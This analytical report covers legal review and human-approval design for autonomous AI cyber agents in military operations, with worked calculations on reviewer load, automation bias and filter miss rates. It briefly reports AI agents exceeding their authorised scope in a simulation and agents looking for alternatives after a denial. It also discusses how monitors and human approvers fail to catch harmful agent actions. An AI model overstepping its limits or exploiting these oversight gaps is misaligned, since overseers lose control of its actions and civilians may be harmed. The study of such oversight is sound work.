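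Scholars disagree on whether cyber tools are weapons, means or methods of warfare. Some class them only as methods, because the damage comes from the target computer's reaction to the instructions it receives. Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer who has carried out weapons reviews, and Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons law, take a broader view in their chapter of the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. They argue that autonomous cyber software can be a weapon or means of warfare if its designers intend or expect it to cause damage or harm in armed conflict. The classification affects what is reviewed, because a review of a method usually covers general procedures for a category of operations, not each piece of software.

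A tool is new when a state first studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. It may need another review if the state modifies it substantially or takes on treaty obligations that affect its legality.

The review covers the tool's normal or expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused and no reviewer could foresee every misuse. A committee at the conference that drafted the article recorded this understanding in 1975. Tattersall and Copeland expected most cyber tools to be built for a single operation, which would make their normal use easy to state. This expectation fits Stuxnet much better than an AI agent with general-purpose tools, which could disable a military server one week and search a hospital's network the next. For such an agent, the reviewer has to define normal use by the limits placed on the agent, and approve it only with those limits in place.

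States outside the Protocol, including the United States, have a less certain duty. Few lawyers claim that Article 36 has become customary law, which would bind these states too. A narrower customary duty to check means of warfare before fielding them has more support. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding expert account of the law on cyber operations, includes such a duty. On that view, a state outside the Protocol that classes its cyber tools as methods rather than means has no legal duty to review them.

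The US defence department has committed to reviewing cyber capabilities that are weapons or parts of weapons. Each armed service conducts its own reviews, and the Army substantially revised its regulation on them in 2019. ECHOTRIBBLE would need a review if the Army classes it as a weapon. That classification seems hard to avoid for a tool meant to disable or delete things on enemy machines.

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, is a separate safeguard. It requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2012 text does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations" (quoted in Haataja, 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*). The January 2023 edition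 also excludes cyberspace capabilities. It is unclear whether the directive was revised again in 2026. Under the 2023 text, ECHOTRIBBLE would not need the directive's senior approvals but would still need the Army's own legal review.

### The nine steps applied to the port agent

International law does not prescribe a procedure for a review. Tattersall and Copeland propose nine steps, building on guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The table applies these steps to the port agent, assuming the commander's state has ratified the Protocol.

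| Step | Facts the reviewer needs | Condition the reviewer could attach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and performance | How the agent, gateway and target check work; failures on the range | The approval covers only the tested versions, used together |
| 2. Normal or expected use | The kind of target, the intended effect and the network around it | The agent may pause one service on one server and make no copies |
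| 3. New weapon, means or method | What is new in the software; whether a pause in service counts as harm | The review includes the tools that give the agent access to the port |
| 4. Specific prohibitions | The state's treaties; any dangerous substances that port computers control | The agent may not touch systems that control such substances |
| 5. General law of war | The server's links to the cranes and bookings; how well a restart works | Planners obtain fresh reconnaissance; the agent stops if in doubt |
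| 6. Other international law | Countries the traffic crosses; files left in the port | Operators use an approved route and remove temporary files |
| 7. Public interest and conscience | Likely future bans; serious public objections | A minister approves any contentious use |
| 8. Domestic law | Limits on what the armed forces may possess or use | The command obtains any permission that national law requires |
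| 9. Conclusion | The complete file, including failed tests | The approval lists the events that require a new review |

In step 1, engineers have to separate the software from the operation. The same reconnaissance might be used for espionage or for an attack, and a weapons review normally covers only the parts integral to the attack. For the port agent, those parts include the gateway, because the agent would probably fail the review without it.

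Tattersall and Copeland suggest several ways for a state to decide in step 3 which parts need review. It can examine everything integral to the system's normal use, only what directly enables combat functions, parts that engage a legal obligation, or parts that could cause serious harm. Industries such as aviation take this last, risk-based approach to safety-critical software. In Hyrum Anderson's example, an agent damages a water utility on the way to its target. A review limited to combat functions might omit the code that moves the agent between machines, but a risk-based review would include it. The risk-based approach suits AI agents best because they can do harm at any stage.

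Step 4 is short for now, since no treaty specifically prohibited autonomous cyber tools when Tattersall and Copeland wrote in 2021.

Step 5 involves most of the legal work. A conventional review considers whether a weapon causes combatants unnecessary suffering, whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it causes widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The reviewer presumes that soldiers will use the weapon lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption no longer holds once software carries out part of the targeting. The reviewer must then also test how the software applies the targeting rules, including precautions and sometimes proportionality. For the port agent, combatants' suffering is hardly an issue, but the reviewer needs proof that the target check can distinguish the logistics server from the booking machine.

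The reviewer also has to decide how reliable the agent must be. Tattersall and Copeland cite a US advisory board that put typical reliability for conventional munitions at 95 to 99 per cent. The port team's 300 runs on 30 varied ranges provide only as much information as about 81 independent runs. If all 300 were clean, they would support a reliability of at least about 96 per cent, which is within the range for munitions. But many munition failures are duds, whereas a failure by the agent might shut down a city's container bookings. The reviewer should therefore set one limit for runs in which the agent stops without doing anything and a much stricter one for runs in which it changes the wrong machine.

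The agent's classification in step 3 also affects step 6. A 1907 Hague Convention bars warring states from moving munitions across neutral territory but lets their communications pass through neutral networks. Sending an agent classed as a weapon through a neutral country's cables might therefore break the ban on moving munitions. The gateway reduces this risk because the agent stays in its home country and only its commands travel. Step 6 may also cover human rights law, though states disagree on how far it applies to cyber operations.

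Step 7 includes the Martens clause, which appeals to custom, humanity and public conscience to protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. States disagree on whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful. The public interest is a more practical matter, since a state shouldn't spend years building something that a coming treaty may ban.

At the end, the reviewer approves the tool, approves it with conditions or rejects it. Conditional approval seems right for the port agent, provided it stays behind its gateway.

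Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School has listed sixteen points for reviews of weapons that use AI, and many overlap with these steps. His list usefully adds reconstructability, because investigators must be able to work out afterwards what the system did. It also includes deactivation and additional review, which matter most when the software changes after the state has approved it.

### Software that changes after approval

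A rifle approved in 2020 is much the same in 2026, but a supplier may replace an agent's model twice in a year. Lawyers could not keep up if every change required a full review, but if no change did, the approval would soon apply to software that had since been replaced.

Tattersall and Copeland propose reviewing such a system during development, after further training, and against its performance in use. Only non-trivial changes would need a new review. A change to how the software spreads, what damage it does or what it targets would need one, but a new way into the same network, with the same effect on the same target, might not.

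This test works well for fixed programs but could miss the most dangerous change to an AI agent. A new model can have the same target and intended effect but be much more willing to act outside its scope, as successive OpenAI models were in the AISI simulation. Replacing the model should therefore always trigger a new review.

The gateway can enforce this by refusing commands from any version that the reviewer hasn't approved. A smaller change, such as a corrected error message, might need only repeat tests and a short legal check. Other lawyers have proposed that a system should deactivate itself after a set period or when a critical safety feature degrades. The port agent, for example, could lose its permission to act if the gateway stopped recording its commands.

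Freezing the software delays security repairs. The command can shorten the delay by keeping the range and the review file ready, but a unit under attack will still be tempted to install a repair before consulting the lawyer.

### Behaviour that reviewers can't explain

Engineers can't predict what a large language model will do on an unfamiliar network by inspecting the model. But Tattersall and Copeland argue that lawfulness depends mainly on effects. In their view, if tests show that the effects are predictable and lawful, the reviewer doesn't need to know how the model reached each decision. They find no separate legal requirement that the model be explainable.

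The ICRC goes further and holds that reviewers must understand an autonomous weapon well enough to anticipate how it will operate in its expected circumstances. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, also warns that autonomous software can be brittle, meaning a small change in its input may cause an arbitrary change in its output. The ICRC's position seems stronger for a general-purpose agent. Without some explanation, the reviewer doesn't know which features of the range produced the good results, or whether the port shares them.

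Margulies proposes using more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, with at least one system monitoring the main agent. For the port agent, it would be better to base the approval on the parts of the system that people can explain. An engineer can show the reviewer exactly which commands the gateway lets through. The reviewer can then assume that the agent will choose the worst of those commands and assess whether the result would be lawful. Even read-only commands need checking, because a network scan can crash some older industrial controllers. This method doesn't measure how often the agent will succeed, but that is more a concern for the commander than for the legal reviewer.

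### Operations that fall short of an attack

Many rules on targeting apply only to an "attack", and states and scholars disagree on when disabling a computer is violent enough to count as one. Some require physical damage, or at least a loss of function that only new parts can repair, while the ICRC considers a loss of function alone to be enough.

The port agent pauses a service and leaves the data intact, so some governments would not consider this an attack. A design feature that makes mistakes easier to undo could therefore exempt the operation from the rules on attacks, and perhaps the tool from legal review.

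For parties to the Protocol, Article 36 largely closes this gap because it covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. Methods include activities that are designed to weaken the enemy's military operations but are not attacks, such as pausing a supply server. The duty of constant care towards civilians also applies to military operations in general. For example, forces that corrupted the training data for an enemy's targeting system would have to consider whether that system might then strike civilians.

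States outside the Protocol rely more on policy. According to Tattersall and Copeland, the United States and Britain seem to classify cyber capabilities as methods but still accept that these capabilities should undergo a full weapons review. A government can withdraw such a policy more easily than it can leave a treaty.

The largest gap concerns peacetime tools. Tattersall and Copeland find no duty to review a tool that a state doesn't intend to use in armed conflict. An automatic hack-back system could therefore run for years without a weapons review, even though its first mistake might start an armed conflict.

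### The law on automatic hack-back

International law doesn't prohibit a state from letting software block hostile traffic at its own border. But if the software causes effects in another country, three prohibitions may apply, and Haataja shows that they treat accidents differently.

| Rule | When a response abroad breaks it | Does an unintended effect count? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | States disagree; physical damage or disruption of government functions is usually enough | Yes, in states that treat sovereignty as a binding rule |
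| Non-intervention | The response coerces a state over a matter it may decide freely | No, the responding state must intend to coerce |
| Ban on the use of force | The scale and effects resemble those of physical force | Yes |

States disagree widely about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems does, whereas New Zealand says that not every intrusion does. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. A program that follows British legal policy might therefore commit what France considers a violation every time it enters a French computer.

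Haataja illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system called Chaos, which defends one state's networks against another. Few states would object if Chaos only traced the source of an intrusion, but the state using it would need a legal justification if Chaos disabled the source.

Self-defence permits force only as a necessary and proportionate response to an armed attack. Chaos would have to attribute the operation to the other state, assess its physical effects and establish that blocking the traffic wouldn't be enough. Haataja concludes that engineers could program some technical thresholds, but that deciding whether an armed attack has occurred also takes political and strategic judgment that no one can code in advance. Anticipatory self-defence would be harder still, because Chaos would have to predict what the other state was about to do.

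Most intrusions are less serious than an armed attack, so countermeasures are the more likely justification. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state uses to make the responsible state comply with its obligations. It must be proportionate, and a state that misjudges who was responsible acts at its own risk.

Margulies argues that a strict reading of proportionality rewards the state that strikes first, because damage can spread within seconds. He would allow the victim state some leeway over the scale of its response if it had taken feasible precautions, including mapping the opponent's network beforehand, regularly reviewing how the software performs, and helping to repair damage to third states. He presents the duty to take such precautions outside armed conflict partly as a proposal. The stronger reason for it is that a state that took care can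 more easily show that its response was proportionate.

Legal leeway over the scale of a response doesn't help a state whose software responds against the wrong country. Suppose a system identifies the right state 95 per cent of the time and responds automatically to 200 intrusions a year. About ten of its responses would hit a state that had done nothing. Until attribution is far more accurate, a state has good legal reason to automate blocking intrusions at home but not disrupting systems abroad.

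### Judgments made before launch

Under the duty of precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain if they expect that harm to be excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

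Lawyers disagree on whether people can make these judgments beforehand and program the results into software. Those who think so argue that the law places the duties on people, who can perform them before launch. Tattersall and Copeland say programming moves the human decision from the moment force is used to the earlier moment when the software is released. They add that tight limits can make the task easier. If the software may act only when the risk to civilians is minimal, it doesn't have to weigh their suffering against a military gain.

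Opponents reply that proportionality compares things with no common unit, such as delayed medicine and delayed fuel. The comparison also changes with events. If the enemy's fuel convoy leaves the port at midnight, disabling the loading server an hour later achieves much less, but the harm to the city stays the same. Tattersall and Copeland accept that no algorithm in 2021 could make the whole assessment as people do, although military software could already estimate the damage from a bomb.

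Both sides accept that people must make the judgment, so they disagree mainly about how long it stays valid. Suppose the port assessment rests on ten facts about the network, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of changing on any day. If the reconnaissance is one day old, the chance that at least one fact has changed is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If it is three weeks old, like the command's map, the chance is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.99²¹⁰).

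Some international lawyers accept an autonomous cyber attack without real-time human control, but only in very narrow circumstances. The commander must have validated the target beforehand, and the target must be easy to identify from technical data and have no connection to civilian infrastructure. The surroundings must be static and predictable enough for planners to rule out harm to civilians with certainty. The software must be predictable, reliable and explainable, and must suspend or abort the attack if there is any doubt. These conditions avoid the hardest part of the dispute, which is weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because the commander is already certain that no civilians will be harmed.

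The port operation fails these conditions because the logistics server shares a network with the cranes and the container bookings. On this view, a person must be able to step in while the agent is working, though this leaves open which actions need separate approval. The command can still program part of the judgment. The commander decides beforehand how much disruption would be excessive, for example any halt to the cranes, and the gateway restarts the server if that happens. The software checks only whether that limit has been reached, and a person weighs the harm against the target's value. If that value falls during the night, only the commander can decide that the operation is no longer worth the harm.

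### How much outsiders can learn from secret reviews

By 2021, according to Tattersall and Copeland, fourteen states had publicly acknowledged carrying out weapons reviews, and China, Russia, Japan and South Korea had also claimed to do so in UN talks. Britain and Australia had disclosed that their reviews cover cyber capabilities, and the United States had disclosed that its reviews cover cyber weapons. More recent legal scholarship still describes the number of states that have made such disclosures as small. The three states' statements concern general policy, so they don't show how many cyber tools each has reviewed. States that disclose nothing may also review their cyber tools.

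Tattersall and Copeland report that most states review a weapon only at the end of development, while a few review it in stages. A final review puts more pressure on the reviewer to approve the weapon, because rejecting it would waste the whole project, and the reviewer may work for the ministry that paid for it. Reviews in stages give lawyers a chance to change the design before changes become expensive.

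The procedures don't show whether reviews prevent harm. Outsiders can't tell whether a state secretly refused a dangerous tool or approved it and used it undetected. Even a public disaster would not by itself show whether the reviewer had missed a fault or the operators had ignored a condition of the tool's approval.

Governments could publish how many cyber tools they approve, approve with conditions, refuse or send back for another review each year, without describing the tools. A ministry could also test its reviewers by giving several teams the file of an invented tool with ten planted faults, such as a target check that reads only the machine's name, and counting how many faults each team finds.

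## Deciding which actions need human approval

If the law requires a person to be able to step in while the port agent is working, the command still has to decide which actions should wait for that person's consent. The agent may take thousands of actions in a night, and most of them, such as opening a folder, are trivial. People who have to approve every action will have little attention left for the one that disables a server, but if they approve none, they may learn of a mistake only from the damage it causes.

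### Sorting actions before launch

Planners can sort actions by four properties. Reversibility is whether and how quickly operators can undo the action. Possible civilian harm is the worst plausible result if the action is a mistake. Uncertainty covers how likely the agent is to be wrong and whether anything besides the agent can check its facts. The time available is how long the action can wait, compared with how long a competent person needs to review it.

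*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a Keele University paper on AI in software security, bases a rule on almost the same properties. Software may act alone only if people can quickly undo the action, the harm would be small, an independent check exists, and an adversary can't influence what the software sees. If there is no time for review, the software may act within limits that a person set in advance, provided the action is reversible or independently checkable and a supervisor can veto it. Serious or irreversible actions need individual approval. If an irreversible action can't wait for approval, the software must not take it.

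Under this rule, a defender's software could block a hostile address for an hour without human approval, but scanning or attacking a live system would need approval for each target. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important property, because an error that people can undo is only a setback.

The rule also separates three human roles. An operator approves individual actions. A supervisor sets the limits within official policy and monitors the software. An accountable owner decides which kinds of action may run without approval and answers for the results. Ghanem wants the owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. In the port case, the commander would be both supervisor and owner, so the person who wants the server disabled would also decide how easily the agent may disable it. The next higher headquarters could be the owner instead.

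| Action in the port | Reversibility and possible harm | Uncertainty and time | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files on ordinary machines | Nothing to undo; little harm | Low; no hurry | The commander, once, before launch |
| Scan a crane controller | A crash could stop the unloading of food | High, because older controllers may fail; no hurry | The commander, for each controller, on the engineer's advice |
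| Pause the loading service | A restart should undo it; some civilian cargo may be late | Depends on the target check; several hours | The commander, at the time, after the engineer and legal adviser confirm the facts |
| Restart the server if the cranes stop | Limits the harm | Low; minutes | The commander, before launch; the gateway then acts without asking |
| Delete data or backups | Hard to undo; a long outage | Irrelevant | Nobody; the gateway blocks it |
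| Extend the hours, add a target or change the model | Exposes more systems to later mistakes | High; can wait for another night | The headquarters that issued the authorisation, after a new legal check |

The software should apply these classes in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies the prohibitions first and lets nothing override them. It then allows the actions on a low-risk list and sends everything else to a person. This is a safe default because actions nobody foresaw reach a human. However, a low-risk list that is too short overwhelms the person with harmless requests, while one that is too long lets dangerous actions run without review.

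An action can also change class during the night. Pausing the loading service may do little harm while the berths are empty but a great deal while a ship is unloading medicine. The list should therefore state the conditions for each permission, and the gateway should refer the action to a person when a condition no longer holds.

### Four views of how much approval to require

The case for requiring human approval of every consequential act starts from people's legal duties. In a passage quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), the ICRC holds that those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgements that fit the context. Any AI system used in a physical or cyber attack must enable them to do so. These judgements can go out of date, and approval just before the act is the last chance to correct them. Approval also makes it harder for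 an officer to feel that the machine made the decision.

When consequential acts are rare, this view is easier to follow than it sounds. The port agent might take 7,200 actions in six hours, but only pausing the loading service is meant to affect anybody, so the commander would have one decision to make. A team defending a network under heavy attack might face hundreds of such decisions, and the time spent on approvals would rise quickly.

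Some international lawyers would let the degree of human control vary with the context, but would still have people decide how much force to use and when to respond in self-defence. Stuxnet, for example, targeted one kind of industrial controller in a plant with a closed network, so it needed less supervision than an agent on a network that soldiers and civilians share. The best argument for this approach is that one rule for all operations would be too strict for some and too loose for others. But someone has to classify the context, and a commander in a hurry has a motive to call it simple. The command should therefore write the criteria beforehand and have someone other than that commander apply them.

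An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that requiring human approval can do harm, because an attacker who needs only minutes can strike while a repair waits hours for review. However fast software analyses an attack, the defence cannot act until a person decides. The article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026.

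The Cipher Brief limits this argument to decisions in which speed matters most. It also raises the question of what the human in the loop does. Human review may add little unless the reviewer repeats all the software's work, which would cancel much of the software's benefit. A middle course is to check only one decisive fact, such as whether a machine serves a hospital. The tracker measures how fast attackers move, but not how much damage they do while a defender waits for approval.

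A simple comparison shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, D the cost of delay when an alarm is real, W the cost of acting on a false alarm, and r the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches. Ignoring real alarms that the reviewer wrongly dismisses, review is worthwhile if:

r × (1 − q) × W > q × D

Suppose half of all alarms are real, waiting for a reviewer loses 50 hours of work when the alarm is real, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of false alarms. Waiting then loses an average of 25 hours per alarm. If wrongly isolating a laptop loses two hours of work, review saves an average of only 0.8 hours per alarm, so the software should act at once. If wrongly isolating a payroll server loses 200 hours, review saves 80 hours, so the software should wait for approval. But if the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of false alarms, the saving for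 the payroll server falls to 20 hours, and the software should act at once there too.

At the port, D is close to zero because the logistics server will still be there in ten minutes. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument for automatic defence than for automatic attack.

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, thinks a weapon should be judged by whether it can select and attack targets in compliance with the law of war, rather than by how much control humans have over it. In his reading, the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to perform it, and states have never agreed that a human must. Software may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. If so, requiring human judgement could lead to more civilian deaths.

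Jensen is right that a signature doesn't make an attack lawful, and that a careless approval protects nobody. But his argument depends on a capability that agents have yet to demonstrate in tests. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra went outside its scope in more than a quarter of runs. Until agents do much better, human approval is one way to achieve the compliance he wants, and commands should judge it by how many mistakes it stops.

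### Army Cyber Command's practice

Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) decides task by task what its AI agents may do on their own. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build the agents, initially with nearly a dozen civilians and service members under a colonel. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reports that the task force began with a few jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents.

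Each agent receives the same work role as a human and trains for it, practising in a sandbox, a closed environment, before it works on the Army's own network. Ceder, writing in Military Times, reports that every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised. According to MeriTalk, the humans check the agents' work and retrain them when needed, and the command gives the agents more autonomy as they prove themselves.

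Approving tasks one by one is sensible because an agent that sorts alerts well may still be bad at isolating machines. Starting in a sandbox is also sensible. But a daily check finds mistakes only after they happen. Lt. Gen. Eubank's assurance that all work has a human in the loop is therefore hard to reconcile with the process he described at the October conference, which is mostly checking and retraining.

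The agents' speed also limits what a daily check can cover. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent does roughly 60 days of the officer's work in one day. A person could redo less than 2 per cent of that in a day. The check must therefore rely on samples, and its value depends on how people choose them.

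Eubank told the same conference that none of the agents had yet strayed and that the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The claim about the agents' record is the command's own, and it means little without the number of tasks they performed. The plan covers only reducing the guardrails, but a sound process would also state which events return an agent to closer supervision, such as one serious mistake or a new version of its model.

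Ghanem's rule would require a named person, independent of the team that runs the agents, to take responsibility each time an agent's limits are widened. ARCYBER's board, however, belongs to the command that wants the agents to succeed. The board also faces public pressure to approve wider limits. MeriTalk quotes the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, saying that the Army can't "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears".

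Pugh also said that Project Griffin's defensive agents would respond within parameters a human operator has set. This arrangement fits Ghanem's rule well for quick and reversible defensive measures on the Army's own network. It would be much harder to justify for ECHOTRIBBLE, which is meant to act on other people's machines.

### The load on reviewers in the port case

Suppose the port agent proposes 1,200 actions an hour and a person needs 90 seconds to review one. Reviewing every action would take 1,200 × 90 = 108,000 seconds, or 30 hours of work for each hour of the operation. The command would need 30 reviewers working at once, without breaks.

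Suppose instead that an automatic filter refers 3 per cent of the actions to a person. Reviewing those 36 actions would take 54 minutes of each hour, so one reviewer could keep up but would have only six minutes an hour left to watch the operation.

The average also leaves out the time requests spend waiting in a queue. If requests arrive at random and a single reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, each request waits nearly seven minutes on average before the reviewer starts on it. Adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait to about 12 seconds. The operator on watch in the port case therefore needs a colleague, even though one person seems to be enough on average.

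Suppose that 12 of the 1,200 actions would be harmful, and that the filter refers nine of them (75 per cent) to the reviewer. The other three pass without review. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the nine, another 1.8 pass on average, so 4.8 harmful actions an hour get through the approval process. The gateway's fixed limits may still stop some of them.

The filter may also catch fewer than 75 per cent of harmful actions if it uses the same kind of model as the agent. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which a checker misses harmful actions by the system it checks by the rate at which it misses harmful actions that testers planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the agent's own harmful actions are no harder for the checker to spot than the planted ones. If the filter misses 25 per cent of planted actions but 50 per cent of the agent's own, the ratio is 2. Six of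 the 12 harmful actions then pass the filter, the reviewer misses 1.2 of the other six, and the total missed rises from 4.8 to 7.2.

### How carefully people review

The reviewer's 80 per cent is the most doubtful assumption, because people tend to accept a usually reliable machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers, whose AI coding agents ask permission before running commands.

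Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a specially built environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic filter, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

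The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the filter. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the filter missed, about 5 per cent, compared with nearly 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. The testers and the filter thus tended to miss the same commands, which makes a second check less useful.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the code wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work or an officer in a war. They also faced one dangerous request among many harmless ones, whereas the port reviewer would find nine harmful actions among 36, which should keep attention higher. Still, the gap between 80 per cent and 13.6 per cent is large, and the port reviewer would reach the fiftieth request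 after 83 minutes.

According to Anthropic, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

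*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others. Knowing about a danger therefore doesn't guarantee care, though the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the lax approvals came first. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

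Human review can fail partly because approval requests give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request may show the command that runs a setup file but not what the file will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust, so a cyber command would be wrong to count approvals as proof that an agent is reliable.

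None of these people was a soldier or a network defender. Trained operators under orders may take more care, but they may also be more tired, for example on a night shift. Ghanem cites older work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that even experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently right, and recovered when its reliability varied.

The table repeats the port calculation with different reviewers. Its rates come from Anthropic's experiment, which involved a very different task, so the table shows how much the result depends on the reviewer but doesn't predict what would happen.

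| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught by people, per hour | Harmful actions that pass, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people review everything and catch 80% | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 30 people review everything and catch 13.6% | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| The filter refers 3%; the reviewer catches 80% | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| The filter refers 3%; the reviewer catches 13.6% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| The filter blocks the 3% and asks nobody | 0 | 3 |

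If the filter blocks the actions it would have referred to a human, fewer harmful actions pass than with even a good reviewer. But it also blocks 27 harmless actions every hour, and the agent may fail at its task. In an attack on a shared civilian network, failing is usually better than letting a harmful action through, but in defence, blocking too much may leave an intruder in place.

Automatic filters also miss some cases. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with invented attacks, it missed 12 per cent at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated systems sometimes failed to notice agents exceeding their permissions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes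 to live infrastructure.

When human checkers miss mistakes, a governance board may also underestimate an agent's error rate. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its checkers notice 13.6 per cent of them. The board sees about three mistakes and may believe the error rate is 0.3 per cent when it is 2 per cent. To correct for this, ARCYBER could plant known faults in the agents' work and measure how many the checkers find.

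### Making approval worth more

A command can improve approval by asking for it less often and at a better moment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to do this. Approving a whole session reduces interruptions but requires the user to trust everything that follows. Approving a plan gives the user more to judge. Screening by risk, which sends only risky actions to a person, is the one option that could provide both few interruptions and strong security.

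For the port, the commander could approve the plan before launch and then approve pausing the server just before it happens. A risk filter could screen the actions in between. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people think about the plans they review. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so a change of plan should need fresh approval.

Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. At the port, the engineer and the operator could each identify the logistics server from the raw evidence without knowing which server the agent had chosen. If all three agree, the commander has good reason to trust the choice. The request to the commander should then describe the effect, such as "military loading stops; container bookings continue", as well as the command.

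Reviewers should swap every hour, and testers should slip in a few false requests each night so that reviewers stay used to rejecting them. If a reviewer doesn't respond, the agent must treat the request as refused. After a refusal, the agent should give up the goal as well as the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives when a person denies permission, which is unwelcome if the person objected to the goal.

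### An attempt to score human control

If human control comes in degrees, a number might help a government compare systems. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.25 × U + 0.25 × P + 0.30 × O + 0.10 × T + 0.10 × A

U is how well the state understands the system, and P how well it can predict the targets. O is the ability to override the system, T the time available to intervene, and A the quality of the records for a later audit. The pass mark rises as the target becomes more likely to be civilian:

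Pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With π = 0.85 and R = 15, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. If the target is certain to be civilian (π = 1) and R is still 15, the pass mark is 0.98.

Nayak and colleagues scored eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states. All scored between 0.19 and 0.66, with Stuxnet at 0.44 and NotPetya at 0.23. To show that a system could pass, they also scored an imaginary defensive AI with a legal review, full logs and a working stop command, and it received 0.91.

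They then asked three separate instances of a large language model to score the same cases without seeing the original scores. The instances gave the imaginary system 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark, which reversed the only favourable result. They also scored every real operation lower than Nayak and colleagues had. The paper concludes that it is uncertain whether any usable system would pass.

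The close agreement among the three raters is weak support for the scale, because they were instances of one model, with the same training and possibly the same errors. No human experts rated the cases. The weights and the value of R are also choices, as Nayak and colleagues acknowledge, and no court has adopted them. A system can also get a high total despite a low score on one component. For example, a system with full marks everywhere except 0.60 for override still scores 0.88.

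The scale helps to locate a weakness. Suppose the port operation scores 0.75 for understanding, 1 for prediction, 0.5 for time and 1 for records. Nayak and colleagues give 0.5 for override if the operator needs a link that may fail, which brings the total to about 0.74. If the link never failed, override would score 1 and the total would rise to about 0.89, just above 0.875. An engineer could use this to argue for a better connection, but it gives a commander no basis for claiming that the operation is lawful, because attacking a purely civilian target is unlawful however well people control the attack.

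### Who answers for a delegated act

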